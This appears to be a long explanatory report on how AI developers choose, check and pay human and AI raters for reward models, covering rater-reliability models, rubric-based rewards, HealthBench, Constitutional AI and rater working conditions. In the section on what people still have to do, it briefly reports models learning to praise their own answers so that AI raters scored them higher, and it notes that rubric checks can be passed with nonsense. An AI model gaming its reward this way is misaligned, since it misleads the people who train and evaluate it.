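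P is hard to measure for one person, though, because someone who sees the same two responses 50 times will remember their first answer and repeat it. The developer would instead need many pairs with similar gaps, which it cannot identify without a good reward model.

The researchers tested their procedure in a simulation with two raters whose true β values were 0.01 and 1. They scaled the estimates so that the larger one was 1, and found a mean squared error of 0.061, which they describe as accurate. The typical error is therefore about 0.25, which is small enough to tell these two raters apart, but the procedure could easily mix up raters with β values of 0.6 and 0.8.

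Liu and colleagues estimated the reliability (β) of 14 groups on 22 subjects in PRISM. To set the scale, they fixed β at 1 for every group on the first subject. Fixing it for one group would have been enough, and fixing it for all 14 assumes that they are equally reliable on that subject. In a separate simulation, they added errors to the β values that the system used to choose raters, and the system still performed well. But the errors were always upwards, so the simulation did not test what happens when the system underestimates a good rater and stops asking them.

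Dropping raters is risky because a system learns nothing more about people it no longer asks. *A Survey on Cost Types, Interaction Schemes, and Annotator Performance Models* (2021) describes a common safeguard, which is to usually choose the rater who seems best but occasionally choose one at random. It also warns against relying on a single rater per question early on, since wrong answers distort the system's estimates of both the raters and the questions.

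Measuring raters' accuracy takes much more work when they specialise, because each rater has to be tested separately on each subject. To estimate a rater's accuracy on one subject to within about nine percentage points, the developer needs the rater to answer roughly 100 questions whose correct answers are known. For 22 subjects, that is 2,200 answers from every rater before the system can choose well. Broader subjects would reduce the number but hide some of the differences in expertise that the system relies on.

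### Do raters want the same thing?

These methods all assume that everyone has the same idea of a good response and that raters differ only in how reliably they recognise it. Freedman and colleagues state this assumption and leave differences in values to other work. If it is false, a system can wrongly treat a rater with an unusual opinion as unskilled.

Suppose nine raters prefer short answers and a tenth always prefers long ones. The tenth rater is perfectly consistent, but a model that requires β to be zero or more will set this rater's β to about zero, and the system will stop asking them. The Dawid–Skene method will instead estimate that the tenth rater is always wrong and count each of their votes as evidence for the other response. The same could happen to a rater who notices a kind of harm that the other nine overlook.

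Freedman and colleagues warn that estimates of β could be biased against people with a particular educational or cultural background, causing the system to ask them less often and lose their perspective. They suggest auditing the estimates and limiting how unevenly the system can distribute questions.

PRISM's creators collected it to study how people's preferences differ, so assuming a shared idea of quality suits the dataset poorly. The statistical survey by Liu, Shi and Sun itself describes the variation between PRISM's users as a scientific signal rather than a nuisance. It also raises the question of whether a reward model should aim for an average preference, a group's preference or an individual's. A developer has to answer that before asking which raters are reliable.

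The model in *From Social to Individuals* (Xu, Xiong and colleagues, 2018) assumes that most people follow a common preference and a few depart from it. It estimates the common preference first and adds personal differences only where the data support them. In a set of film ratings, farmers and artists differed most from the common preference, while writers and homemakers were close to it. A system built this way could keep asking an unusual rater and record the answers as a different taste, but it would still need a test with known answers to tell a different taste from a mistake.

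### Do simulated raters behave like people?

Simulated raters in these experiments follow the Bradley–Terry formula, so they hardly ever make a mistake when one response is much better. Real raters can miss very large differences, because a bigger difference in quality is not always easier to notice. For example, an answer that recommends ten times the safe dose of a drug is far worse than a correct one, but someone without medical training may see almost no difference between them.

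People also have habits that the formula leaves out. Xu and colleagues describe raters who click on the same side whenever they are tired or a pair is confusing, but choose normally when the difference is obvious. Others always click on one side to get paid quickly. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that their model of raters leaves out systematic biases, so it does not cover shared errors such as a preference for long answers.

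Simulations can therefore show that a method works if its assumptions hold, and they give good reason to think that treating all raters alike wastes information. But they don't reveal how often a system would choose the wrong person in practice. None of these projects estimated the reliability of real raters, used those estimates to decide who should get new questions, and then compared the resulting language model with one trained on randomly assigned questions.

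Until someone runs that experiment, a developer has good reason to start with a simpler method. It could test raters on each broad subject using questions with known answers, send most questions to those who did well on that subject, and assign the rest at random. The developer could use the random share to check whether the chosen raters make fewer mistakes. Random assignment would also keep some questions going to raters who are better than their test scores suggest.

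## When can written criteria or AI raters replace direct expert rating?

Even a system that always picks the right rater needs that person's time for every question. Developers can save much of this time by having experts write down what a good answer should contain. A program or an AI rater can then apply these criteria to as many answers as training requires.

### What tests can check

The change is clearest in code. In the leap-year example, a rater had to remember the century rule and try 1900 each time the model wrote a new program. A programmer can instead write one test that a function passes only if it rejects 1900 and accepts 2000. The computer runs the test on every new program and gives a reward of 1 for passing and 0 for failing, regardless of how long the comments are or how confident the explanation sounds.

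Expertise still matters, because someone has to think of testing 1900. If the programmer tests only 2023 and 2024, the faulty program earns the full reward every time.

Even thorough tests check only what a program does when it runs. Suppose two programs pass every test. One has clear variable names and reuses the project's own date functions, while the other repeats 40 lines of code that the project already contains. Both get the same reward, although most of the project's maintainers would accept only the first.

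Automatic checks can also replace the quality a developer cares about with one that is easy to measure. Mehta, Panavas and colleagues (2026), in *ComplexConstraints and Beyond*, criticise IFEval, a popular test of how well models follow instructions, for this reason. A program checks its 25 kinds of constraint, such as word counts and forbidden characters, so a model can write nonsense and still pass if it avoids commas and the letter "c". (The researchers work for Surge AI, which sells expert-written data, so they have an interest in the alternative.)

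Developers can use tests and written criteria together. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes a project that got better results by combining automatic checks for questions with fixed answers and rubrics for open-ended ones than by using either alone. Another project used rubrics to penalise faulty reasoning in mathematical solutions that a check of the final answer would have accepted. Similarly, a readability criterion could penalise code that passes its tests but is hard to read. Experienced programmers disagree about matters such as commenting, so it would be safer to base this criterion on a software project's own style guide than on one expert's taste.

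### From criteria to a reward

Suppose a user writes that one side of their mother's face has suddenly drooped and her speech is slurred, which are signs of a stroke. A doctor writes three criteria for the answer:

- +5 if it tells the user to call an ambulance immediately
- +3 if it tells the user to note when the symptoms began, because some treatments depend on the time
- −4 if it suggests giving her aspirin, which could make a bleed in the brain worse

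An AI rater decides whether an answer meets each criterion. The reward is the sum of the points divided by the highest possible total, which is 8. An answer that mentions the ambulance and the time scores 8/8, or 1. An answer that mentions the ambulance and recommends aspirin scores (5 − 4)/8, or 0.125.

The weights determine how much each mistake lowers an answer's score. An answer that only mentions the ambulance scores 0.625. One that also mentions the time but recommends aspirin scores 0.5, so the safer answer ranks higher. If the doctor had set the penalty for recommending aspirin at −2, the answer with aspirin would score 0.75 and rank higher.

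Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) use a similar formula in *Rubrics as Rewards* and point out that a code test is a rubric with a single criterion. But a computer can run a code test exactly, while an AI rater has to interpret a criterion such as "tells the user to call an ambulance".

Suppose the doctor forgot a criterion about food and drink, which can choke someone who is having a stroke. Two answers both mention the ambulance and the time, but one warns the user not to give her anything to eat or drink, while the other suggests a cup of sweet tea. Both score 1, so training on these scores won't favor the warning over the tea.

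*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) gives a milder example from chemistry. A rubric awards 9 points for saying that carbon dioxide turns limewater milky. An answer that adds a useful fact about the test and one that adds an irrelevant detail both get full marks. The researchers prove that the error missing criteria introduce into a training step has an upper limit proportional to their total weight, so leaving out an important criterion can do more damage than leaving out a minor one.

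### HealthBench

OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) is the best-known attempt to write such criteria on a large scale. It contains 5,000 health conversations, and OpenAI developed it with 262 physicians across 60 countries, according to Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, a guide to running the benchmark. Liu and Liu (2025), in *Dissecting HealthBench*, count 48,562 criteria, almost ten per conversation.

Physicians wrote criteria for each HealthBench conversation, such as which facts an answer must include and whether it should avoid jargon. HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025) reports that GPT-4.1 then checks the answer against each criterion, and that the score is the share of possible points the answer earns. About 39% of the criteria concern completeness and 33% concern accuracy.

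To test GPT-4.1 as an AI rater, OpenAI compared its verdicts with physicians' on 34 criteria that apply to many conversations. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that GPT-4.1 reached a macro F1 of 0.709. This measure gives equal weight to how well a rater identifies met and unmet criteria, and a perfect score is 1. Physicians marked criteria as met 77% of the time, so a rater that always answered "met" would score about 0.44.

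GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians 55–75% of the time, the same range in which physicians agreed with one another. This is a good result for an AI rater, but it doesn't make AI raters and physicians interchangeable. A single AI rater that misapplies a criterion may do so for every answer, making an otherwise random error systematic.

Written criteria also did not remove disagreement among the physicians. Borgohain and Mariathas found that differences in strictness between physicians explained just 2.4% of the variation in their verdicts, and differences between criteria explained 15.8%. The rest depended on the particular case or on inconsistency. Missing context or ambiguous wording in a conversation more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while genuine medical uncertainty had no detectable effect. Developers could therefore prevent some disagreement by supplying the missing details, though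 these gaps explained only about 3% of it.

HealthBench also suggests why experts might be more useful writing criteria than writing answers. Physicians who wrote answers without AI scored 0.13, while those who could use OpenAI's models from April 2025 scored 0.48, about the same as the models alone (0.49). The physicians without AI may have written short answers, which would lose many points because the test gives so much weight to completeness. Their low score therefore doesn't show that they knew less medicine.

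### Training on expert-written and AI-written criteria

Writing criteria for thousands of prompts is expensive, so developers would like AI models to write them too. Two projects from Scale AI, which also sells data from human experts, compared human-written and AI-written criteria by training small Qwen 2.5 models. The table shows the models' scores, in per cent, on questions that were not in their training data. People wrote the criteria for both tests.

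| Source of the reward | HealthBench (Gunjal and colleagues) | Expert science and maths questions (Rezaei and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| AI rater's overall score, no criteria | 23.9 | 36.7 |
| AI-written criteria | 32.0 | 37.1 |
| AI-written criteria based on reference answers | 35.9 | not tested |
| Human-written criteria | 34.8 | 39.2 |

Human-written criteria beat AI-written ones by two to three points in both projects. But the advantage disappeared when the AI could read a reference answer before writing its criteria. Some expert knowledge probably reached the criteria through the reference answers. If so, developers may be able to get good criteria from answers that experts have already written or approved.

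Gunjal and colleagues trained a model to imitate expert answers, and it scored only 20.4%. Expert answers were much more useful as a source of criteria than as examples to copy, at least in this experiment.

The tests probably favour human-written criteria, because people also wrote the criteria used to score the finished models. Some of Rezaei and colleagues' nine measures don't depend on those scoring criteria. Human-written criteria gave better results on seven of the nine, but AI-written ones were slightly ahead on GPQA, a difficult multiple-choice science test (36.6% against 36.2%).

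Rezaei and colleagues then had an AI model add criteria during training. The model compared pairs of answers and turned differences that the rubric didn't cover into new criteria. Adding these to the human-written rubrics raised the score on expert questions from 39.2% to 41.5%, a gain as large as the one from replacing AI-written criteria with human-written ones.

AI-written criteria are improving as well. *Rubricon* (2026) describes a method that refines its rubrics over two rounds. The researchers used these rubrics to train a newer Qwen model on 1,204 HealthBench prompts, then used physicians' criteria to score its answers to 500 others. It scored higher at every checkpoint than a model trained on rubrics from another leading AI method. The researchers did not train a model on the physicians' criteria, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gap between AI-written and physician-written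 criteria remains.

Mehta and colleagues trained a four-billion-parameter model on 1,000 prompts with expert-written rubrics. The share of criteria it met on new prompts of the same kind rose by 15.5 percentage points, and its scores on two outside tests rose by 8.4 and 10.1 points. These gains show that expert rubrics work as rewards, but not that experts were needed to write them, because the researchers report no model trained on AI-written criteria for the same prompts.

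### What AI-written criteria miss

The difference between human and AI criteria looks much larger when AI raters use the criteria to judge difficult pairs of responses. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,147 pairs, including many in which the worse response was longer, better formatted or more confident. Human annotators wrote criteria from the instructions, without seeing the responses. The table shows how often AI raters picked the better response.

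| AI rater | No criteria | Its own criteria | Human-written criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

Neither sampling more AI-written rubrics nor asking the AI to refine them closed the gap with human-written rubrics. The gap was widest on safety, where Gemini 3 Flash was right 25% of the time with its own criteria and 91% of the time with human-written ones, although only about 80 pairs concerned safety.

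In one case, a user asked for Java code that converts every possible SQL database query into a MongoDB query. The human-written rubric required the response to admit that covering every case is unrealistic. The AI-written rubric instead required complete conversion, along with particular software libraries that the user hadn't mentioned. It therefore favoured a program falsely described as handling every query over one accurately described as handling a subset.

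The researchers deliberately chose pairs that mislead AI raters, so a developer should expect a smaller gap than 22 to 28 points on ordinary prompts. This may be one reason the choice of criteria made a difference of only two or three points in the training experiments.

AI-written criteria can also be too easy. In *PanCanBench* (2026), a test about pancreatic cancer, replacing human-curated rubrics with AI-written ones raised models' scores by 17.9 points on average, and the best model reached 95.2%. The order of the models hardly changed, so an easy rubric may be good enough for ranking them. In training, however, it would give similar rewards to good and excellent answers. *RubricRAG* (2026) suggests that AI-written medical rubrics are easier because AI models capture the general intent of a rubric but leave out detailed clinical criteria.

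### Making a little expert time go further

In some projects, experts write general criteria and AI adapts them to each prompt. For *APTER* (2026), domain experts built a reusable list of criteria, with definitions and examples, and reviewed it for gaps and overlaps. An AI system then turned these into rubrics for individual questions and recorded which expert criterion each item came from. If the trained model develops an unwanted behavior, the developer can trace it to a particular criterion and correct it.

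In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026), researchers at the investment company Vanguard had experts grade about 100 attempts to rewrite a question for a search engine and give their reasons. They condensed those reasons into four weighted criteria. Before training, the researchers checked that an AI rater using the criteria ranked attempts in the same order as the experts.

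They also give a reason for preferring graded criteria to a pass-or-fail test. In the training method they used, the model writes a group of answers to each prompt and learns from how each one's reward compares with the group's average, so it learns nothing when every answer gets the same reward. With a pass-or-fail test, this happens whenever all the answers fail, and a model that succeeds 10% of the time will fail all eight attempts at a prompt 43% of the time. Partial credit can give those failed answers different rewards, so the model can still learn from the best of them.

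With the combined reward, answers received different scores in 44% of groups, compared with 6.5% under pass-or-fail scoring, and search results improved by up to 6.7%. However, the combined reward also included an automatic measure of search quality, and the final test used general-knowledge questions instead of financial ones. The experiment is therefore clearer evidence for partial credit than for using financial experts.

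### Constitutional AI

AI raters can also work from broad principles instead of a rubric for each prompt. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic used this approach in *Constitutional AI* to replace crowdworkers' judgements about harm.

The researchers wrote a "constitution" of about ten principles. A model answered harmful requests, criticised its own answers using one of the principles, and revised them. After training on the revisions, it wrote two new answers to each request, and an AI rater chose the one that better fitted a principle. These choices became the preference comparisons for harmlessness. Crowdworkers still supplied the comparisons for helpfulness, and one reward model learned from both.

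Crowdworkers judged the resulting models less harmful than equally helpful models trained on human harm labels. The new models also explained why they objected to a request, whereas Anthropic's earlier models often gave evasive replies. Some of this improvement may come from a change in what Anthropic asked for, because it told the crowdworkers evaluating the new models to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless replies. Anthropic did not collect new human harm labels under that instruction for the experiment.

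In Coyne's terms, an AI rater of this kind extends its designers' judgement. Anthropic's researchers chose the principles in what they call "a fairly ad hoc" way, and recommended that a wider group of people redevelop them. The method makes it easy to apply a principle a hundred thousand times, but it doesn't show whether the public would accept that principle.

### AI raters lean towards the crowd

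A developer who replaces experts with an AI rater may also get judgements closer to a crowdworker's. Jha tested three AI raters on MultiPref, where crowdworkers and more qualified raters had judged the same comparisons.

| AI rater | Agreed with expert majority | Agreed with crowd majority | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B | 46.9% | 53.8% | 6.9 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 42.7% | 47.9% | 5.2 |
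| Gemma-4-26B | 43.2% | 46.9% | 3.7 |

It is unknown why the AI raters leaned towards the crowd. Jha first suspected that random errors in their ratings were hiding an even stronger lean. If so, the most consistent AI rater should have leaned the most, but it leaned the least, so Jha withdrew the explanation. The models may instead have learned from crowdworkers' preferences during training, but Jha could not test this without knowing where the models' training data came from.

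The size of the lean is also uncertain. The figures in the table leave out comparisons on which an AI rater picked a different response when Jha swapped the order of the two. This happened on 24–45% of comparisons, depending on the model. With those comparisons included, the lean was only 2.2 to 4.3 points, and for two of the three models the margin of error included zero.

Developers should check an AI rater against the people it will replace. Agreement with crowdworkers is weak evidence that it can replace doctors or engineers. Developers should also show it each pair of outputs in both orders, since changing the order affected its choices more than the difference between the two groups of people did.

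### Dividing the work between people and AI

Developers can send some comparisons to people and others to AI. Miranda and colleagues, who introduced MultiPref, proposed that a system could learn which to send to each.

In a made-up example, an AI rater is right on 90% of 800 ordinary comparisons but only 55% of 200 specialist ones, while experts are right on 85% of both. The AI rater alone gets 830 right, and the experts alone get 850. Sending only the specialist comparisons to experts gives 890 correct labels, and the experts label only a fifth of the comparisons. Sending them 200 comparisons chosen at random would give only about 834. Nearly all of the benefit in this example therefore depends on predicting which comparisons the AI rater is likely to get wrong.

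Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) divided the work differently in *Skywork-Reward-V2*. People carefully checked a small set of comparisons, using search engines and language models but making the final decisions themselves. To check whether code was correct, they had a language model run it. The researchers then compared a reward model's choices with these human labels to find the model's weak points.

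For each comparison that the reward model got wrong, the system found up to eight similar ones for AI raters to label. If the reward model was right with 90% confidence, the system looked for only one. The AI raters also saw similar comparisons that people had already labelled, so each human judgement could guide many AI judgements. After eight rounds, an automatic process extended the dataset to 26 million comparisons without further human help.

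The best of the resulting reward models outperformed every earlier open model on seven benchmarks. The researchers' tests indicated that the human labels and the AI labels based on them both contributed. But this method can reveal a weakness in the AI raters only if people have labelled something similar. If no checked comparisons involve drug interactions, for example, it won't show that the AI raters judge them badly.

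Choosing which cases to send to experts by predicting where they will disagree may be even harder. Borgohain and Mariathas tried to predict disagreement from features such as answer length and criterion wording. Their best model scored 0.58, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

### What people still have to do

People first have to decide what the user needs, because an AI rater will follow a bad criterion as closely as a good one. Mehta and colleagues give the example of someone who asks for help with their Spanish while fluently summarising an economics article written in Spanish. A rubric based only on the words "improve my Spanish" would reward beginner vocabulary lists. Surge AI's experts therefore read several responses and restate the user's aim in their own words before writing any criteria.

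Experts also test each criterion on the AI rater. They grade an answer by hand and check that the AI rater agrees, then edit the answer so that the correct verdict changes and check that the AI rater's verdict changes too. One such test showed that an AI rater counted "his heart" as alliteration in a poem that was supposed to avoid it, so the expert had to define alliteration more precisely.

Checks like these need to cover the final decision as well as the separate criteria. In one RubricBench case, a response had to be a screenplay and name a real National Football League quarterback. An AI rater found that both responses failed the second requirement, then chose a winner by counting how many of the other criteria each met. Such errors help explain why accuracy stayed around 85% even with human-written criteria. Specialist subjects need the closest checking, because the AI raters that Rezaei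 and colleagues tested matched human verdicts less well on expert criteria than on general ones.

Finally, people have to look for behaviour that no criterion covers. Rezaei and colleagues cite an earlier project in which models learned to praise their own answers, with phrases such as "the following advice is the most relevant", and AI raters often scored the answers as if the praise were true. No criterion covered this because it appeared only during training. In the stroke example, a doctor who occasionally read a few of the highest-scoring answers would notice the cup of sweet tea and could add a penalty for it before the model learned to suggest it to everyone.

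## What does it take to recruit and keep good raters?

A doctor who can spot dangerous advice about a stroke usually has another job. AI developers often find such experts through companies that recruit professionals, screen them and assign them to projects.

### The companies that supply experts

Mercor, one of the largest companies that recruit raters, began in 2023 by matching engineers with technology companies. Its clients have included OpenAI and Anthropic. Its chief executive, Foody (2026), says in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that investors valued it at $20 billion in November 2026 and that its network has more than five million experts. The investment research firm Sacra, in *$350M/year Mercor for human personality*, estimates that Mercor and three competitors, Scale AI, Surge AI and Handshake, each have revenue of at least $1 billion a year.

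Mercor pays about 30,000 contractors a day, or 0.6% of the five million people in its network, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article. Many of them write rubrics, ideal answers or prompts hard enough to make a model fail, rather than compare answers. Josh Dzieza interviewed more than 30 people in this line of work for a 2026 feature in The Verge, which Longreads excerpted.

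An AI system conducts Mercor's first interview by video, and a small percentage of applicants must share their screens to show their work, according to The Lowdown Blog's *The Newest Gig Economy* (2026). A writer whom Dzieza calls Katya recalled that the AI interviewer asked specific questions about her résumé. She then had to agree to a background check and install monitoring software. Some projects add their own assessments.

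An interview can show whether candidates know their field, but not how often they pick the better of two long answers. OpenAI and Meta at least tried to test this when they screened raters.

### Advertised rates and actual earnings

In October 2026, recruiters were offering civil rights attorneys up to $400 an hour, condensed matter physicists $170 and software engineers up to $120, according to a Bloomberg report cited in PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026).

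Pay varies widely between platforms. The job board AITraining.jobs publishes daily figures in *The AI Training Rate Card*. On 4 December 2026, among roles open to US residents, the best-paying platform typically advertised 4.35 times as much as the worst-paying one for the same kind of work. The gap was widest in a category that combines law, medicine and finance, where the median rate was $300 an hour at Surge AI and $24 at Volga Partners. The table covers narrower fields, but includes roles in every country.

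| Field | Highest median rate on any platform | Lowest median rate on any platform |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine and nursing | $180 | $37 |
| Law | $141 | $20 |
| Finance and accounting | $180 | $18 |
| Software and IT | $110 | $30 |

Some of each gap comes from differences in the jobs and countries. A platform recruiting surgeons will advertise higher pay than one recruiting nursing students, even though both count as medicine. For safety work, which includes trying to provoke harmful outputs, the median US rate was $90, and medians for individual platforms ranged from $50 to $150.

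All these figures come from advertisements, and they do not show how many hours of work people get. Mercor's payments give a better idea of earnings. It pays its 30,000 daily contractors a little over $4 million, which is about $133 each, or 20 minutes' work at $400 an hour.

Well-paid work is rare. A researcher at Australia's ADM+S Centre found that people in rich countries with doctorates or similar qualifications could earn A$400–800 an hour for some specialised tasks. Most of the workers the researcher interviewed did general tasks, such as drawing boxes around objects in images, and usually earned A$6 a day or less.

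Pay is also not a reliable sign of skill. According to a worker cited by Business Standard in 2025, GlobalLogic, a contractor that rates AI outputs for Google, paid its own senior raters $28–32 an hour, while people hired through subcontractors earned $18–22 for the same work.

### Is one expert worth nine crowdworkers?

Suppose a domain expert picks the better answer 90% of the time and a crowdworker 70% of the time. If crowdworkers make their mistakes independently, a majority vote of nine of them is also right 90% of the time. So on accuracy alone, it is worth paying the expert up to about nine times as much per judgement.

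The table applies this to 1,000 comparisons. It assumes that crowdworkers earn $20 an hour and that experts earn the highest rates advertised in October. It leaves out the supplier's fee.

| Who judges each comparison | Minutes per judgement | Cost of 1,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Nine crowdworkers at $20 an hour | 6 | $18,000 |
| One software engineer at $120 an hour | 6 | $12,000 |
| One software engineer at $120 an hour, running tests | 15 | $30,000 |
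| One lawyer at $400 an hour | 6 | $40,000 |

The engineer costs less than the crowd at six minutes per judgement but much more at fifteen. If the engineer's accuracy depends on the extra nine minutes, cutting them to save money would make the ratings less accurate.

The ratio of nine crowdworkers to one expert also depends on the developer wanting a dependable label on every comparison. A reward model can learn from single judgements spread over many comparisons, and the expert's advantage may then be smaller. Suppose the shorter answer is better in 52% of pairs, and raters' mistakes have nothing to do with length. Experts will choose the shorter answer 51.6% of the time and crowdworkers 50.8%. The crowdworkers' rate is half as far from 50%, so the developer needs about four times as many of their judgements to detect the preference. Four crowdworker judgements cost $8, which is less than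 the $12 for one judgement from an engineer.

Crowdworkers can be a bad choice at any price if they share the same errors. Suppose they are still right 70% of the time, but all make the same mistake on a fifth of the comparisons and are each right 87.5% of the time on the rest. A majority vote of nine is then right on about 80% of all comparisons, and adding more raters cannot raise that above 80%. Experts can share errors too, so the developer needs some questions with known answers to tell which group is better value for money.

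There may also be too few experts available. If each judgement takes 15 minutes, 10,000 comparisons require 2,500 hours, or about three months for twenty specialists working ten hours a week. A thousand crowdworkers, also working ten hours a week but taking six minutes per judgement, could judge every comparison nine times in under a week. With only twenty specialists, each would also provide 5% of the labels, so one person's unusual standards could noticeably affect the reward model.

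The fields in which raters are scarce also change over time. Foody, who has a commercial interest as a supplier, argues that demand for specialised knowledge grows as models improve. Dzieza describes a linguist who had a year of steady rubric work until late 2025, when it became too hard to make the models fail. The linguist then found openings only for medical experts, human-resources managers and teachers, and had been out of work for five months. Both accounts may be right, since total demand can grow while demand for a particular specialism disappears.

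### Two suppliers and one rating scale

A developer that hires raters through several suppliers may also get ratings that are not comparable. For HelpSteer3, Scale AI provided the raters for the general, science and code parts, and a company called Translated provided them for the multilingual part. All the raters used the same scale, from "slightly better" to "much better" in each direction.

Wang and colleagues found that the final ratings from Scale AI's raters clustered around "better" for one response or the other, while those from Translated's raters clustered around the middle, with neither response clearly ahead. The researchers suggest that Scale AI may have trained its raters, deliberately or not, to give stronger judgements. Alternatively, the multilingual prompts may have been easier, so different models gave answers of similar quality. Those prompts came from ShareGPT, a collection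 of ChatGPT conversations from before April 2023, when users may have kept their requests in other languages simple.

The code prompts also came from ShareGPT, yet their ratings resembled Scale AI's other ratings. This weakens the second explanation but does not rule it out, because people may have asked harder questions about code than they did in Korean or French. Nvidia could have tested which explanation was right by having both suppliers' raters judge some of the same comparisons.

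Nvidia left out comparisons whose final rating was zero, so cautious raters may have supplied fewer usable labels for the same money. If a developer also trains on the strength of each preference, the reward model may give more weight to improvements in one subject only because a different company hired the raters. The Bradley–Terry example with careful and hurried raters showed how this can happen.

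### Questions outside a rater's field

Recruiting experts achieves little if they have to judge subjects they do not know. In December 2024 TechCrunch reported a change in the instructions for GlobalLogic's raters, who were evaluating Google's Gemini models. The raters had been told to skip a prompt if they lacked critical expertise, for example in coding or mathematics. Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* quotes the new rule: "You should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge."

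Raters now had to judge the parts they understood and note that they lacked knowledge of the subject. They could skip a prompt only if much of the information was missing or if it contained harmful material that required a special consent form. One rater objected that skipping had let someone better qualified do the job.

Google replied that raters also give useful feedback on style and format, and that their ratings do not directly affect its algorithms but help it measure how well its systems work. The first point is reasonable if raters score each quality separately, because someone without medical training can tell whether an answer about drug doses is well organised. But a rater who has to give one overall preference may choose a well-organised answer with the wrong dose. The note about expertise then helps only if the developer uses it to give that judgement less weight.

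Given Google's second point, these reports cannot show that Gemini learned medical errors from unqualified raters. Still, a developer that uses ratings to compare versions of a model may release the wrong one if the raters cannot tell which version makes more mistakes.

The following year, a rater told The Guardian that she had to hurry through answers about chemotherapy for bladder cancer, and that she imagined a newly diagnosed patient reading them. Futurism's *AI Grunt Work* describes the interview and reports Google's response that such ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms or models".

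### Less time for each answer

The same Guardian investigation, which a sociologist reposted in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (Casilli, 2025), describes a rater whose time limit per task fell from 30 minutes to 15. In that time she had to read, check and rate responses of about 500 words each, and she began to doubt the quality of her work.

Halving the time limit reduces the time for checking by more than half. At 250 words a minute, a rater needs four minutes to read two such responses, which leaves 26 minutes for checking under the old limit and 11 under the new one, a cut of 58%. Raters find a wrong dose or a missing century rule by checking, so with less time for it, their labels may depend more on how answers look. Neither Google nor GlobalLogic has published ratings made under both limits, which would show how large the effect was.

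Tight deadlines can also change which raters stay. Nearly everyone Dzieza interviewed who had worked for Mercor said that projects became more demanding over time while the pay and the time allowed fell. A television producer, whom Dzieza calls Chris, saw colleagues mention in a group chat that a difficult task had taken them too long, and the next day they were gone. If careful raters take longer, enforcing time limits this way removes them first. In the leap-year example, the rater who stops to test 1900 would be more likely to lose the job than the one who glances at both programs and picks the shorter.

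Chris started turning off the time-tracking software while reading instructions, and worked unpaid after reaching the time limit. When raters do this, the supplier records less time than the tasks really take, and may then set even shorter limits.

### False credentials and borrowed answers

Raters under time pressure may also turn to a chatbot. The Lowdown Blog reports that Mercor requires time-tracking software partly to prevent this, and that its spokeswoman acknowledged the company had caught some contractors using AI to critique AI. One retail expert told Dzieza that Mercor had cut the target time for a task from eight hours to three and a half. She turned off the tracker, asked ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot to help write a prompt that models would fail, and then had another chatbot make the prompt sound more human.

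Nvidia's ban on HelpSteer3's raters using language models makes sense. Without it, a developer who pays an engineer $120 an hour may get a judgement that an AI rater could have given for a few cents. If five engineers ask the same chatbot, their ratings will also share its errors.

AI assistance can be useful when the developer knows about it, as with Skywork-Reward-V2. Secret use of AI is more dangerous because the developer cannot tell which labels contain independent human judgement.

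It is unclear how common false credentials are. A background check may expose an invented law degree, but it won't catch a qualified person who passes the interview and then lets somebody else do the work. The best protection against both is to include questions with known answers throughout a project, particularly ones that specialists get right and popular chatbots get wrong. Even a qualified rater will do badly on these if they have stopped using their own knowledge.

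### Projects that end without notice

Katya's first Mercor project stopped two days after she joined, and a few days later a supervisor announced that the client had cancelled it. She had been counting on the income to rent a flat. Mercor also told raters who were labelling Instagram videos for Meta that their project would last until the end of the year, then ended it in early November. A graphic designer on the project said about 5,000 people were working on it. Mercor invited the raters to a new project with the same tasks, at $16 an hour instead of $21.

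Mercor's spokesperson told Dzieza that contract work can pause or end at any time as clients' needs change. This instability comes partly from how developers train models. A developer that finds its model weak in chemistry orders a batch of data from chemists, then waits to see whether the data helped. It may then want only organic chemists, or no chemists at all. Because raters waiting for work cost suppliers nothing under these contracts, suppliers keep more people available than they need.

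The harm to the developer comes later, when it needs experienced raters and they have left. Suppose new raters are right 70% of the time on their first 50 comparisons, while they learn the guidelines, and 80% of the time after that. Someone who stays for 1,000 comparisons will be right 79.5% of the time on average, but someone who leaves after 100 will average only 75%. When turnover is high, the developer has to go through the learning period again with each replacement.

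Secrecy adds to the difficulty. Katya's managers called the developer only "the client" and did not explain what the data was for, so raters had to guess what role their judgements should play. Confidentiality agreements also stop raters from describing past projects to new employers, so good raters struggle to prove their experience.

Raters at GlobalLogic tried to form a union in 2025, and in September the company dismissed almost 250 people after several had complained about unequal pay, according to an Agence France-Presse article reposted as Casilli's *New Report by AFP*. At least two filed complaints of retaliation with the US National Labor Relations Board. Google said that it was not responsible and that GlobalLogic and its subcontractors employed the workers.

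### Raters who read disturbing material

Developers who want a model to handle violence, abuse or suicide well need people to read about those subjects, sometimes for hours a day. Rachael Sawyer, a rater at GlobalLogic, expected to write but instead had to flag violent and sexually explicit material that Gemini had produced. In an interview with The Guardian quoted in Briefly's *How thousands of overworked, underpaid' humans train Google's AI to seem smart*, she said no one had warned her or asked her to sign a consent form when she started.

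Google's contractors had a consent procedure, since the December 2024 instructions let raters skip harmful content that required a consent form. Sawyer's account suggests that the procedure did not reach everyone, but this is one person's experience. The news reports do not measure how many raters suffer lasting distress, or whether distress makes their labels less accurate.

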